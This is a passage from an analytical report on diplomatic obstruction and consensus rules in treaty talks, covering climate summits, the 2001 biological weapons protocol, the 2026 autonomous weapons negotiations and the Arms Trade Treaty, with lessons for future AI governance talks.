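The Saudi record shows that a country can obstruct climate talks for decades with few consequences for itself. The effect of that obstruction is harder to judge, because a study of one notorious objector cannot show how fast the talks would have moved without it. Other governments also had reasons to avoid strict limits, and the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015 despite Saudi resistance. Saudi Arabia later joined both.

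### At the end of the talks

Near a deadline, a delegation can use up the remaining time with long speeches, requests for translations or calls to its capital. The calls are hard to challenge because ministers often do have to approve a final text. A delegation that wants to finish usually says which paragraphs are waiting for approval and accepts the rest, while one that is stalling keeps the whole text open.

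A late condition can also be either hard bargaining or a pretext for blocking agreement. Negotiators often save their most important demand for the end, when they can see the whole package. In August 2022, on the last day of a four-week conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia alone refused the final document, objecting to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces had occupied. The objection was specific and reflected an obvious interest, so it looked more like hard bargaining than a pretext, but the conference still ended without an agreed text.

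A party may also leave the negotiations. If it says what concessions it wants in return for coming back, it may be a holdout. If it rejects both the draft and any way of improving it, further concessions are unlikely to help.

A chair should have a fallback text ready before the final night. It might contain the articles that everyone has accepted and a date for resuming work on the rest. Delegations that want a weak result may wait for the fallback once they know it exists, so the chair can keep it private or include something they would dislike, such as an early date for the next round.

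Negotiators who need more time sometimes "stop the clock" and carry on as if the deadline had not passed. Ministers of the European Economic Community did this at the end of 1961 and reached a deal on farm policy two weeks later. It worked because they all wanted a deal. A party that wants to prevent agreement can waste the extra time too. Extra time also gives large delegations an advantage. The climate conference in Madrid in 2019 ran almost two days late, and many delegates from poorer countries had gone home before it ended.

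A chair or another delegation can also state publicly who is refusing to agree. Monheim argues that this is more effective when the process has been open, because the objector cannot easily blame its refusal on unfair treatment. But a chair who names the objector may antagonise it and no longer seem neutral. It is usually safer to let another delegation name it, or to rely on independent reporters who record what each country said.

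### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol that would require governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. They worked by consensus in a body called the Ad Hoc Group.

After years of work on a heavily bracketed draft, the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued his own text in late March 2001, with compromises on the points that had divided delegations longest. Three months later, Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that the new administration of George W. Bush was reviewing its policy and would not say whether it supported the text.

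When the group met in July, Tóth's text seemed close to success. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that speakers for more than 50 of about 55 participating states supported it as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American representative, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States would not support the text "even with changes". Rissanen (2001) emphasised in *United States Rejects Protocol* that the US government rejected both the draft and further work on it.

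Mahley said that the protocol would do little to deter a country seeking biological weapons and could expose defence work and company secrets. These objections were serious because a small laboratory can produce dangerous agents with equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors might therefore miss a weapons programme while learning a lot about a legitimate company. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and give governments a basis for asking questions.

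Mahley had said two weeks earlier that export controls also divided the delegations. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to ease restrictions on trade in biological equipment, but the United States regarded those restrictions as a protection against weapons programmes. Some analysts believe the talks would have failed even without the American decision, because other governments were withholding agreement until they got what they wanted. Because the United States refused early, those governments never had to reveal whether they would have accepted the final text.

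The refusal alone was not necessarily obstruction, because the other parties could in principle have drawn up a separate treaty. In December, on the last day of the convention's review conference, the United States went further and proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which would have stopped the others from continuing to negotiate in the group. The delegates could not agree and suspended the conference for a year. When they returned in 2002, they settled for a programme of annual meetings.

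The United States had told the group in July that it remained "firmly committed" to fighting biological weapons and would develop other ideas, according to the transcript published by International Information Programs (2001), a State Department office. Such a promise is easier to assess if it comes with a proposal and a date, but the July statement gave only a period of several months for exploring alternatives.

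Everyone knew that the United States had refused, but this did not change its position. The European Union, Russia, Iran and many others expressed disappointment, most of them cautiously. China and India did not comment individually but joined a statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries (Rissanen, 2001, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*). Publicly naming a major power has little effect when it is willing to defend its refusal, especially if other governments are privately relieved.

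Tóth's text made the American position clear, but only after six and a half years and 23 sessions. He could hardly have tested that position during the policy review, because Washington had not yet settled it. A chair of AI talks could face the same problem after an election in a leading AI country. Before presenting a final text, the chair can wait for the new government to settle its position or ask it for a written list of objections. Waiting may lose the support of other governments, and the new government may follow its first list with more.

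### When ambiguous wording helps

Negotiators sometimes end a dispute with words that each side can read differently. This can save a text if nobody has to act on the difference. In Katowice, the conference welcomed the "timely completion" of the 1.5°C report. Governments that accepted the findings could say the conference had welcomed the report, and Saudi Arabia and its allies had still not endorsed the science. Scientists and governments could use the report in the same way under either reading.

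If negotiators must later choose between the readings of an ambiguous phrase, the ambiguity only postpones their dispute. The 2022 mandate for the plastics talks called for a treaty covering the "full life cycle" of plastic. Many governments took this to include limits on production, while oil producers wanted to concentrate on waste. The phrase helped to start the talks, but delegates could not draft an article on production without deciding what "full life cycle" meant, and they were still arguing about that four years later.

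A clause requiring "independent evaluation" of frontier AI models could cause similar trouble. One government might accept a contractor chosen and paid by the developer, while another might insist on a public institute with full access to the model. Once a developer had to arrange a test, the two governments would disagree about whether it had complied.

Postponement can still be worthwhile if the parties are likely to learn something useful in the meantime, or if the agreement creates a way to settle the question. The 1992 climate convention asked rich countries to adopt policies "with the aim of" returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The wording was vague enough for the United States to join. The convention also required countries to report their emissions and created a conference to review the commitments. In 1995 that conference found the commitments inadequate and began the talks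 that produced the Kyoto Protocol.

Before accepting vague wording, a delegate should ask who will interpret it, when, and by what decision rule. If the parties must interpret it by consensus, an objector can block the interpretation as easily as it could have blocked the original text.

### What research on chairs has found

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that a chair with few formal powers can affect the result, mainly through control over procedure and access to information that parties hide from each other. Governments conceal how far they would compromise, so they may fail to agree even when a deal would suit them all.

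Suppose one government would accept ten inspections of AI laboratories a year but says that five is its limit. Another would settle for eight but demands twelve. Their public positions do not overlap. If both tell the chair their real limits, the chair can propose any number from eight to ten. The number chosen affects which government gains more, and Tallberg expects chairs to use this power partly to serve their own interests. His article is purely theoretical, though he tested the argument in a separate book, mainly on negotiations in the European Union.

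Monheim compared the Copenhagen and Cancún summits. He argues that the interests and power of the main countries hardly changed between the two, but the way the negotiations were managed did. He interviewed 55 people, including negotiators from every coalition, UN officials and organisers. All said the Copenhagen process lacked transparency, and 97 percent found it exclusive. 76 percent called the Cancún process transparent, and 87 percent called it inclusive.

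The interviewees also described rivalry within the Danish government. The prime minister took over as president of the summit in its final days and admitted to delegates that he did not know "your rules". The Mexican foreign minister, who presided in Cancún, was an experienced diplomat, and 95 percent of interviewees expressed support for her. Monheim believes trust in her discouraged parties from blocking the outcome, although Bolivia still objected.

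Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, which compares Copenhagen with the 2015 Paris summit using 31 interviews and written records. The French chairs held closed meetings and proposed their own compromises, and the parties let them. Delegates had rejected similar methods when the Danes tried them. Walker and Biedenkopf attribute the difference to trust, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for success. Trust depended on whether delegates thought the chair was competent, fair and well disposed towards them.

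These studies make it plausible that good management matters, but they cannot show how much. The interviewees knew how each summit had ended, and people tend to remember a failed meeting as badly run. In Monheim's comparison, the failed Copenhagen summit also came before Cancún, so negotiators in Cancún could use the compromises made in Copenhagen and feared that another failure would destroy the UN process. Both would have helped Cancún succeed, as would better management, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

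Depledge raises several of these doubts in her review of Monheim's book (Global Policy's *Book Review*). The book adds two more pairs of conferences, on biosafety and trade, but in each pair a success again followed a failure. Depledge gives more weight than Monheim to the groundwork laid by the failed meeting. She also notes that Cancún had fewer delegates, fewer heads of government and much lower expectations. She would most like to know whether the Mexicans could have rescued Copenhagen.

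She also points out that the organisers of all the successful conferences Monheim studied came from developing countries, while those of the failures came from richer ones, a pattern he leaves largely unexplained. Developing countries form the majority in such talks and are more sensitive to exclusion, so they may more readily trust a chair from another developing country. With only six conferences, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

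Monheim accepts that even perfect management cannot persuade governments to act against their interests. He expects it to help most when those interests overlap slightly and the parties have trouble finding the overlap. In AI talks, a trusted chair could therefore do more to bring in a holdout or reassure a suspicious developing country than to win over a blocker. Governments that want an agreement have reason to care who chairs the talks. But they often cannot choose on merit, because many bodies rotate the post among regions or give it to the host country.

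## A worked case: the autonomous weapons talks of 2026

Governments met in Geneva in September and November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons under the CCW. In September an expert group finished a draft of what an agreement might contain, and in November the parties decided what to do with it. Both meetings ran into the early hours of a Saturday and ended with a weaker text than most governments wanted.

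### Twelve years of talks

In 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, whose task grew slowly. In 2021 they asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but it used all three years of its mandate.

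Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) suggested that the long mandate was meant to hold back work on the subject in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In early November 2023, shortly before the parties adopted that mandate, 164 states backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Support had hardly changed since 2023, although the later resolution demanded more. The October vote was in the First Committee, and the full Assembly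 normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

Support for negotiating within the CCW grew much faster. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, counted just over 40 states ready to negotiate when the experts met in March 2026. By the end of that week there were more than 70, partly because a group of African states had joined. In September the count reached 76, including 70 CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 made up 55 percent of the parties, enough to win a simple majority vote but not to reach a decision by consensus.

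### The expert session in September

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a single draft since 2024. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), began with the understanding that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did. Before that point, a delegation could therefore withdraw its consent to any paragraph, even one the others had long treated as settled.

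The July 2026 draft contained four paragraphs of prohibitions. In a working paper for the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) particularly emphasized the one that would forbid using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. A separate paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Operators who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge the danger to civilians, and investigators need a traceable record to find out why a weapon hit the wrong target.

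On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. He explained his changes in a meeting that was automatically transcribed, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed one of the prohibitions, which according to Austria covered manufacturing, among other matters. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Some delegations did not recognise other terms, probably those on predictability and reliability, as agreed legal language, but he had kept them because they were important to many others.

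Most speakers were ready to settle. France and Canada could accept the draft as it stood, and Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward. Russia welcomed it as "another step in the right direction" but wanted more fine-tuning. The United States praised the overall approach. Its main concern was whether the draft stated the law accurately, which it called "really a technical exercise".

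By Friday the United States and Russia had both proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomats quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States had also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position. One diplomat saw this as an American effort to reach consensus. Another said the American position had hardened over the previous six months, so the changes were probably more than final legal corrections.

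The group's mandate was about to expire, and supporters of the draft accepted the deletions rather than risk having no report to take to the November conference. The table compares the earlier drafts with the final report, as the ICRC, the chair and Human Rights Watch describe them.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention | Still includes a description of these weapons |
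| Human role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control needed to comply with the law |
| Prohibitions | Four paragraphs in July; the chair cut one on 3 September | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| Technical standards | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | None of these terms; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
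| Stages covered | Included design and development | No reference to design or development |
| Applicable law | All international law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Ethical considerations | No reference |

The loss of the technical standards may matter most in practice. A laboratory can measure how reliably a weapon distinguishes a tank from a bus, and negotiators could later set a level that every weapon must reach. It is harder to say when a weapon's effects "can be understood". One defence of the deletion is that humanitarian law treaties do not require weapons to be explainable, so listing this as a legal duty would have misstated the law. But the group could have followed the American delegate's own suggestion on Thursday to distinguish legal principles from other points, and kept the four standards as recommended practice.

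Delegations pointed out other gaps the following week at a preparatory meeting for the November conference. Panama noted a lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement, and France wanted more work on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

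Russia and the United States did not block the report, and the group had never before agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Their conduct in September therefore looks more like hard bargaining than an attempt to prevent any result. The deadline gave them much of their bargaining power, because they had less to lose than the others if the report failed.

### Whether existing law is enough

At the preparatory meeting, governments also explained what they wanted next. Russia repeated its view that existing humanitarian law is enough. It added that each state should decide how humans control its weapons, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups, to clarify how existing rules apply. India also wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.

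Supporters of a treaty agree that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but they disagree with the objectors about whether its general rules give enough guidance. Suppose a commander activates a system that will search 50 square kilometres for a day and attack any vehicle that resembles a rocket launcher. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. But the commander does not know where or when the system will strike, or how many civilians will be nearby. Existing treaties do not specify whether one advance judgement covering the whole area and day is enough. One army might allow this search, and another only an hour-long search over open desert. Austria argued that without common rules, such differences in national interpretation could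 undermine the law.

The American position partly supports this point, because rules that need several more years of expert work are not yet clear in practice. But the answer need not be a treaty. Armies could follow agreed guidelines, which governments can update more easily as the technology changes. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, although general rules against unnecessary suffering already existed. A specific ban is easier to teach to soldiers and harder to explain away. However, blinding lasers were much easier to define than autonomous weapons, and armies had not come to depend on them.

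Some objections to autonomous weapons are moral, and a more precise account of humanitarian law would not answer them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross committee, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a "moral red line" and that better technology cannot fix this.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

Before the conference, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (an additional treaty under the convention), according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. A third proposal, between these two, was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

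#### Monday to Wednesday

On Monday 16 November Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The conference could not adopt its agenda, and proceedings stopped before noon. The president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, sent delegations into informal consultations, but six hours later he still had no solution. Russia's representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

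The objection was predictable because Russia had raised it in November 2024, and the parties had to hold that year's annual meeting informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted only 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, so it did little to prepare the parties for the next dispute.

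Russia had set out its terms in a paper for a 2025 meeting on one of the CCW's protocols, published by the United Nations (2025). The paper proposed that each non-state observer could speak only once, in an informal segment after states had discussed every substantive item, and would have to avoid politics. Thöni could have used this paper to seek a compromise before the conference. But such a deal would have restricted some of the best-informed critics in the room, so other governments might well have refused it.

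Russia got much of what it wanted even though it did not win the argument. Delegations held much of the week's discussion in closed informal sessions and only a few meetings in public. The dispute also set back work outside the autonomous weapons talks. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said procedural disagreements had prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the rest of the convention, according to A News.

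Meanwhile, according to Magnus Løvold, a clear majority supported the proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed record of what followed. Løvold is a partisan source, since he works for a fund that supports a treaty, and he reports some events second-hand, but agency reports and the conference president confirm several of the main steps.

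#### Thursday to Saturday

By Thursday evening, square brackets surrounded all the operative parts of the majority's proposal. Delegations were arguing over whether the new instrument should create new rules or mainly "clarify" and "codify" existing ones. Russia was demanding the edits described earlier to unrelated passages, while France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics.

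On Friday Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The talks ran past their 6 p.m. deadline, and delegates had to move to a smaller room upstairs because technicians were preparing the main hall for the opening of the world chess championship. Before midnight a group of delegates gathered tightly around Russia's representative, and later 15 delegates negotiated on a staircase, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

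The table follows the proposed mandate as Løvold records it.

| Time | Proposed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty negotiation with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the negotiation and the treaty are in doubt |
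| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same mixture without the presumption | A binding treaty becomes one possibility among others |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing on legal force |
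| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions |

According to Løvold, delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This might have been true or a tactic. It would have been easier to check on Wednesday, when other governments could have raised it in Moscow, than at 3:30 on a Saturday morning. At 4:30 the delegates came out and announced the result.

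### What the parties agreed

The new mandate gives the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They can recommend what legal form it should take, including a binding protocol. The majority got the two years it wanted, and the United States gave up its demand for five. The parties left the instrument's legal force open, which favours the objectors because any one of them can stop it from becoming binding.

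The mandate is still an advance on earlier ones. The experts previously worked on "possible measures" and then on the elements of an instrument, and they now have to produce the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" may also matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019, on a proposal by Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. However, the cybercrime mandate specified a convention, and the CCW mandate does not.

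The missing reference to prohibitions and restrictions is harder to assess. Thöni told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate under humanitarian law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Supporters can cite his statement when they propose a ban, but Russia can answer that the parties considered the reference and removed it.

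### Whether Russia stood alone

Accounts of the final night differ on who was responsible. A diplomat told the news agency AFP that "only one delegation" was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, apparently meaning Russia. In the same report, the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Thöni said that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate", and Løvold blames both Russia and the United States.

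These accounts are easier to reconcile if they concern different disputes. Russia may have been the only delegation still openly resisting the word "negotiate" late on Friday, but Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding rules. In September, Le Poidevin had named India and Turkey among the states that shared the American preference for something closer to guidelines.

If Russia had accepted negotiations on a protocol, one of these governments might have objected instead. It is impossible to tell, because a delegation gains nothing by repeating an objection that another is already making. The American concession on the length of the mandate is also weak evidence, because Washington gave up little by making it while Russia was blocking stronger wording.

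China abstained in October. It had told the preparatory meeting that it supported the development of rules and wanted a "mutually acceptable mandate", but it did not say whether the result should be a treaty. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The main European military powers neither led the opposition nor insisted on a treaty. France said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Britain asked for a mandate that built on the report and could "command broad support", without mentioning negotiations or binding rules. Germany had submitted a joint paper with France, Belgium and Singapore, which suggests its position was close to France's. This fits the flexible position its foreign ministry took in November. All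 three governments had made themselves available as mediators, but they had also let the objectors know, two months in advance, that they would probably settle for less.

Russia acted more like a blocker in November than it had in September. It objected to the observers, then to unrelated passages, then to "negotiate" and finally to "prohibitions and restrictions", while the others made one concession after another. Yet it eventually accepted a mandate, which a government that wanted no process would have refused. One explanation is that Russia preferred weak talks in the CCW to no talks there, because a collapse might have sent the majority to a forum where Russia has no veto.

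### What the majority could have done

Supporters of a treaty had good reasons to accept the weak mandate. The expert group's mandate was ending, so the work in the CCW would have stopped without a new decision. All the major military powers are in the CCW, and a treaty without them might do little to change how they use these weapons. Nakamitsu noted that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". Meyer said leaving with nothing would be terrible for the world and for the UN.

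But two more years of talks also have drawbacks. By 2028, armies will have bought more autonomous weapons and trained their soldiers to use them, so they will have more to give up. A continuing CCW process also gives hesitant governments a reason to oppose a separate treaty. Stop Killer Robots made this complaint about the 2023 mandate, and events over the next three years partly supported it. The CCW group produced a useful report, but no government began treaty negotiations elsewhere.

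Letting the conference fail would have shown that the majority was prepared to leave the forum. Russia had said in September that moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive, so the threat of leaving might have worked. It was also a gamble, because Russia could stay outside any treaty the others made. A collapse would have disappointed governments that wanted rules but valued the CCW more. It might also have damaged the September report, because the objectors could have disowned it.

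The majority could have bargained better without going that far. If Løvold's sequence is right, the majority gave up the protocol, and then the presumption of a protocol, before Russia had accepted the word "negotiate". It could have made each concession conditional on one from Russia. For example, it could have offered to leave the legal form open if Russia agreed to negotiate prohibitions. Russia might have refused that too, but supporters would have kept the stronger text as their position for the next round.

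Thöni could also have put the 2:00 text to a formal meeting and asked whether anyone objected. Russia would then have had to object on the record, and any government relying on Russia to block the text would have had to decide whether to join in. Thöni could have proposed the weaker text a few minutes later. But a public confrontation might have hardened Russia's position and led it to block the weaker text as well. The majority was already so close to settling that a president who wanted a result had little reason to take that risk.

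Panama had raised another possibility in September, citing the joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference to consider it if a majority of the parties agree. The 70 parties that supported negotiations were enough for a majority. This route avoids a veto over the mandate, but the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself. An objector could still block the protocol, but only after the others had written a complete treaty, which might be useful if they later took it elsewhere.

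Panama also proposed that if the next mandate was not for negotiations, the experts should meet for no more than five days. But the United States wanted more meetings a year. A shorter schedule would waste less of the diplomats' time if the objectors were stalling, but it would leave less time for the technical work that any agreement needs.

States can still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, since its mandate does not prevent this. Supporters of treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did so. Løvold argues that states serious about autonomous weapons now have to do the same. The October vote suggests that many states would join them, but it does not show how many. South Africa, which asked for a clear negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks outside the convention because this could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also opposed splitting the work between forums.

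Supporters could pursue both routes at first, taking part in the expert group while drafting their own treaty. They could also agree on a date in 2027 by which they expect the group to be discussing specific prohibitions. If Russia or the United States still refused to discuss any by then, governments such as South Africa would have a stronger reason to reconsider.

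## Choosing a forum and a decision rule that one party cannot block

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have to decide whether to stay in the CCW and accept its consensus rule. Governments that want rules on frontier AI have not yet chosen a forum, so they can still consider the decision rule when they choose one.

### How the rule shapes the text

Under consensus, negotiators often weaken a draft before anyone objects to it. Suppose seven governments are discussing how many safety tests a developer must run on each new model, and none are required now. The most tests each government would accept is 2, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12. If they need consensus, there is no point in proposing more than 2. If five votes out of seven are enough, they can propose 6. Either text might pass without an objection on the last day, so no one could tell from the record of that meeting how much the veto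 had weakened the text.

The political scientist Arild Underdal described the "law of the least ambitious programme" in a 1980 study of fisheries negotiations. He argued that when all the significant parties must agree, and they consider a measure only on its own merits, they can do no more than the least enthusiastic party will accept. He recognised that arguments, payments or pressure might move a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that a party has a real veto only if it is pivotal, that is, if the others cannot go ahead without it. Hovi and Sprinz note in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol entered into force after the United States had rejected it.

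*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a "veto player" as an actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory, adding a veto player can never make change easier, and change becomes harder as the players' preferences move apart. A hundred governments with similar views may therefore agree more easily than three with very different ones.

Once a rule exists, Underdal's law predicts that the weakest proposal will prevail, while Tsebelis's theory predicts that the existing rule will stay in place. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed imposing them, but afterwards any permanent member could veto lifting them. If a consensus body adopted a testing requirement for AI, opponents of the requirement would likewise find it hard to repeal, and supporters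 would find it hard to update as the technology changed.

The most reluctant party does not always get what it wants under consensus. In the 1980s, Britain was the least willing member in European talks on pollution from large power plants, where decisions had to be unanimous. Other governments compensated the countries that had sided with Britain, and Britain gave way once it was isolated. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled because the reluctant group was larger, but succeeded after the rule changed to majority voting.

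The order of proposals can matter too. Suppose one government wants ten tests and another wants five, but both prefer either number to none. If the chair calls for a decision on ten first, the government that wants five can refuse, knowing that the other will then accept five. If the chair starts with five, the government that wants ten can refuse and get ten. The order has this effect only if a rejected proposal cannot come back, which a chair can rarely guarantee.

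### The arithmetic for 128 parties

If each of the CCW's 128 parties has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, and each decides independently, the chance that all of them accept is about 28 percent (0.99^128). At 99.9 percent per party, the chance of consensus rises to about 88 percent. A 50 percent chance of consensus requires about 99.5 percent per party.

If all 128 parties vote, a two-thirds majority requires 86 of them. A proposal would almost surely pass under this rule in both cases. If each party's probability of accepting were only 80 percent, the proposal would still pass more than 99 percent of the time, while consensus would be practically impossible.

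However, governments consult allies and regional groups, so they tend to accept or refuse together. An estimate that treats their decisions as independent is therefore too low for consensus. If the 128 parties formed eight blocs whose members always agreed, and each bloc accepted with probability 99 percent, consensus would succeed 92 percent of the time. A vote would be slightly less certain to pass, because many parties could refuse at once.

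Conflicts between parties lower the chance of consensus because a concession that wins over one government may lose another, as could have happened over export controls in the biological weapons talks. Holdouts lower it further.

The calculation also assumes that all parties are equally willing to accept, which is probably its most misleading assumption for AI talks. If 127 parties are certain to accept and the last has a 10 percent chance of accepting, consensus also has a 10 percent chance. A chair who faces one determined blocker therefore gains little from increasing support among the other parties.

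### Declaring consensus over an objection

A chair can try to overcome an objection by ruling that it does not prevent consensus. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, did this at the Cancún climate conference in 2010. The climate talks have no agreed voting rule, so she could not call a vote.

On the evening of Friday 10 December, Espinosa presented compromise texts without brackets and gave delegations about three hours to study them. When they returned, dozens of speakers endorsed the package, though many criticised parts of it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). Delegates gave her standing ovations. By the time the formal meeting began, any government that wanted to object knew it would be opposing almost everyone else.

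Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, objected anyway, arguing that the emission cuts on offer would allow about 4°C of warming and that the text referred to a list of national targets that did not yet exist. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its sixteenth session* (2011) recounts that Espinosa promised to put Bolivia's position on record, asked its delegation to let the conference finish, and declared the decision adopted.

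Solón protested that consensus required the absence of any explicit objection. Espinosa replied that consensus did not mean unanimity, let alone a right of veto, according to *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections* (Raman, 2010), which is sympathetic to Bolivia. The American envoy, Todd Stern, suggested that the climate talks had in practice worked by "general agreement rather than consensus".

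Solón was right under the usual meaning of consensus. Espinosa prevailed because the agreement could work without Bolivia and no other government joined his objection, although Cuba and Ecuador shared some of his criticisms. Solón warned, "It may be Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow" (Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*).

A powerful country can retaliate if it is overruled. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president of the climate conference declared an extension of the Kyoto Protocol adopted while Russia was trying to object. At the next session, in Bonn in June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine demanded an agenda item on how the conference takes decisions. The dispute kept one of the convention's two permanent working bodies from doing any work for two weeks. A CCW president who overruled Russia would risk a similar disruption, and other military powers might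 defend Russia's veto to protect their own.

### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

Supporters of a blocked text can also take it to a body that decides by vote, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. The UN General Assembly began work on rules for the trade in conventional weapons in 2006. In 2009 the United States made consensus a condition of its support, and the other governments accepted this to keep the largest arms exporter in the talks.

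The first UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty failed in July 2012, when the United States asked for more time. A second met for two weeks in March 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on the last day, so the conference president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus. But in the resolution that set up the conference, governments had already instructed him to report to the UN General Assembly soon afterwards. Costa Rica introduced a resolution there with the treaty text attached.

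On 2 April, five days after Woolcott's ruling, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three objectors voted against it, while China, India and Russia abstained and the United States voted in favour. Angola and Cape Verde later said they had meant to vote in favour, according to UNODA (2013), the UN's disarmament office.

The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'* summarises the objectors' reasons. Iran complained that the treaty did not ban arms transfers to foreign occupiers, and Syria complained that it did not ban transfers to unauthorised armed groups. North Korea did not want exporters to judge importers' human rights records. Syria also denied that it was obstructing the treaty and blamed the governments that had ignored its concerns.

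The consensus rule still shaped the text that the Assembly put to a vote. Woolcott had prepared each draft hoping that everyone would accept it, and the Assembly adopted the last one unchanged. Cuba and Indonesia complained that the text favoured exporters over importers. Underdal's law would predict such a bias in talks where the major exporters had a veto, although importers had one too.

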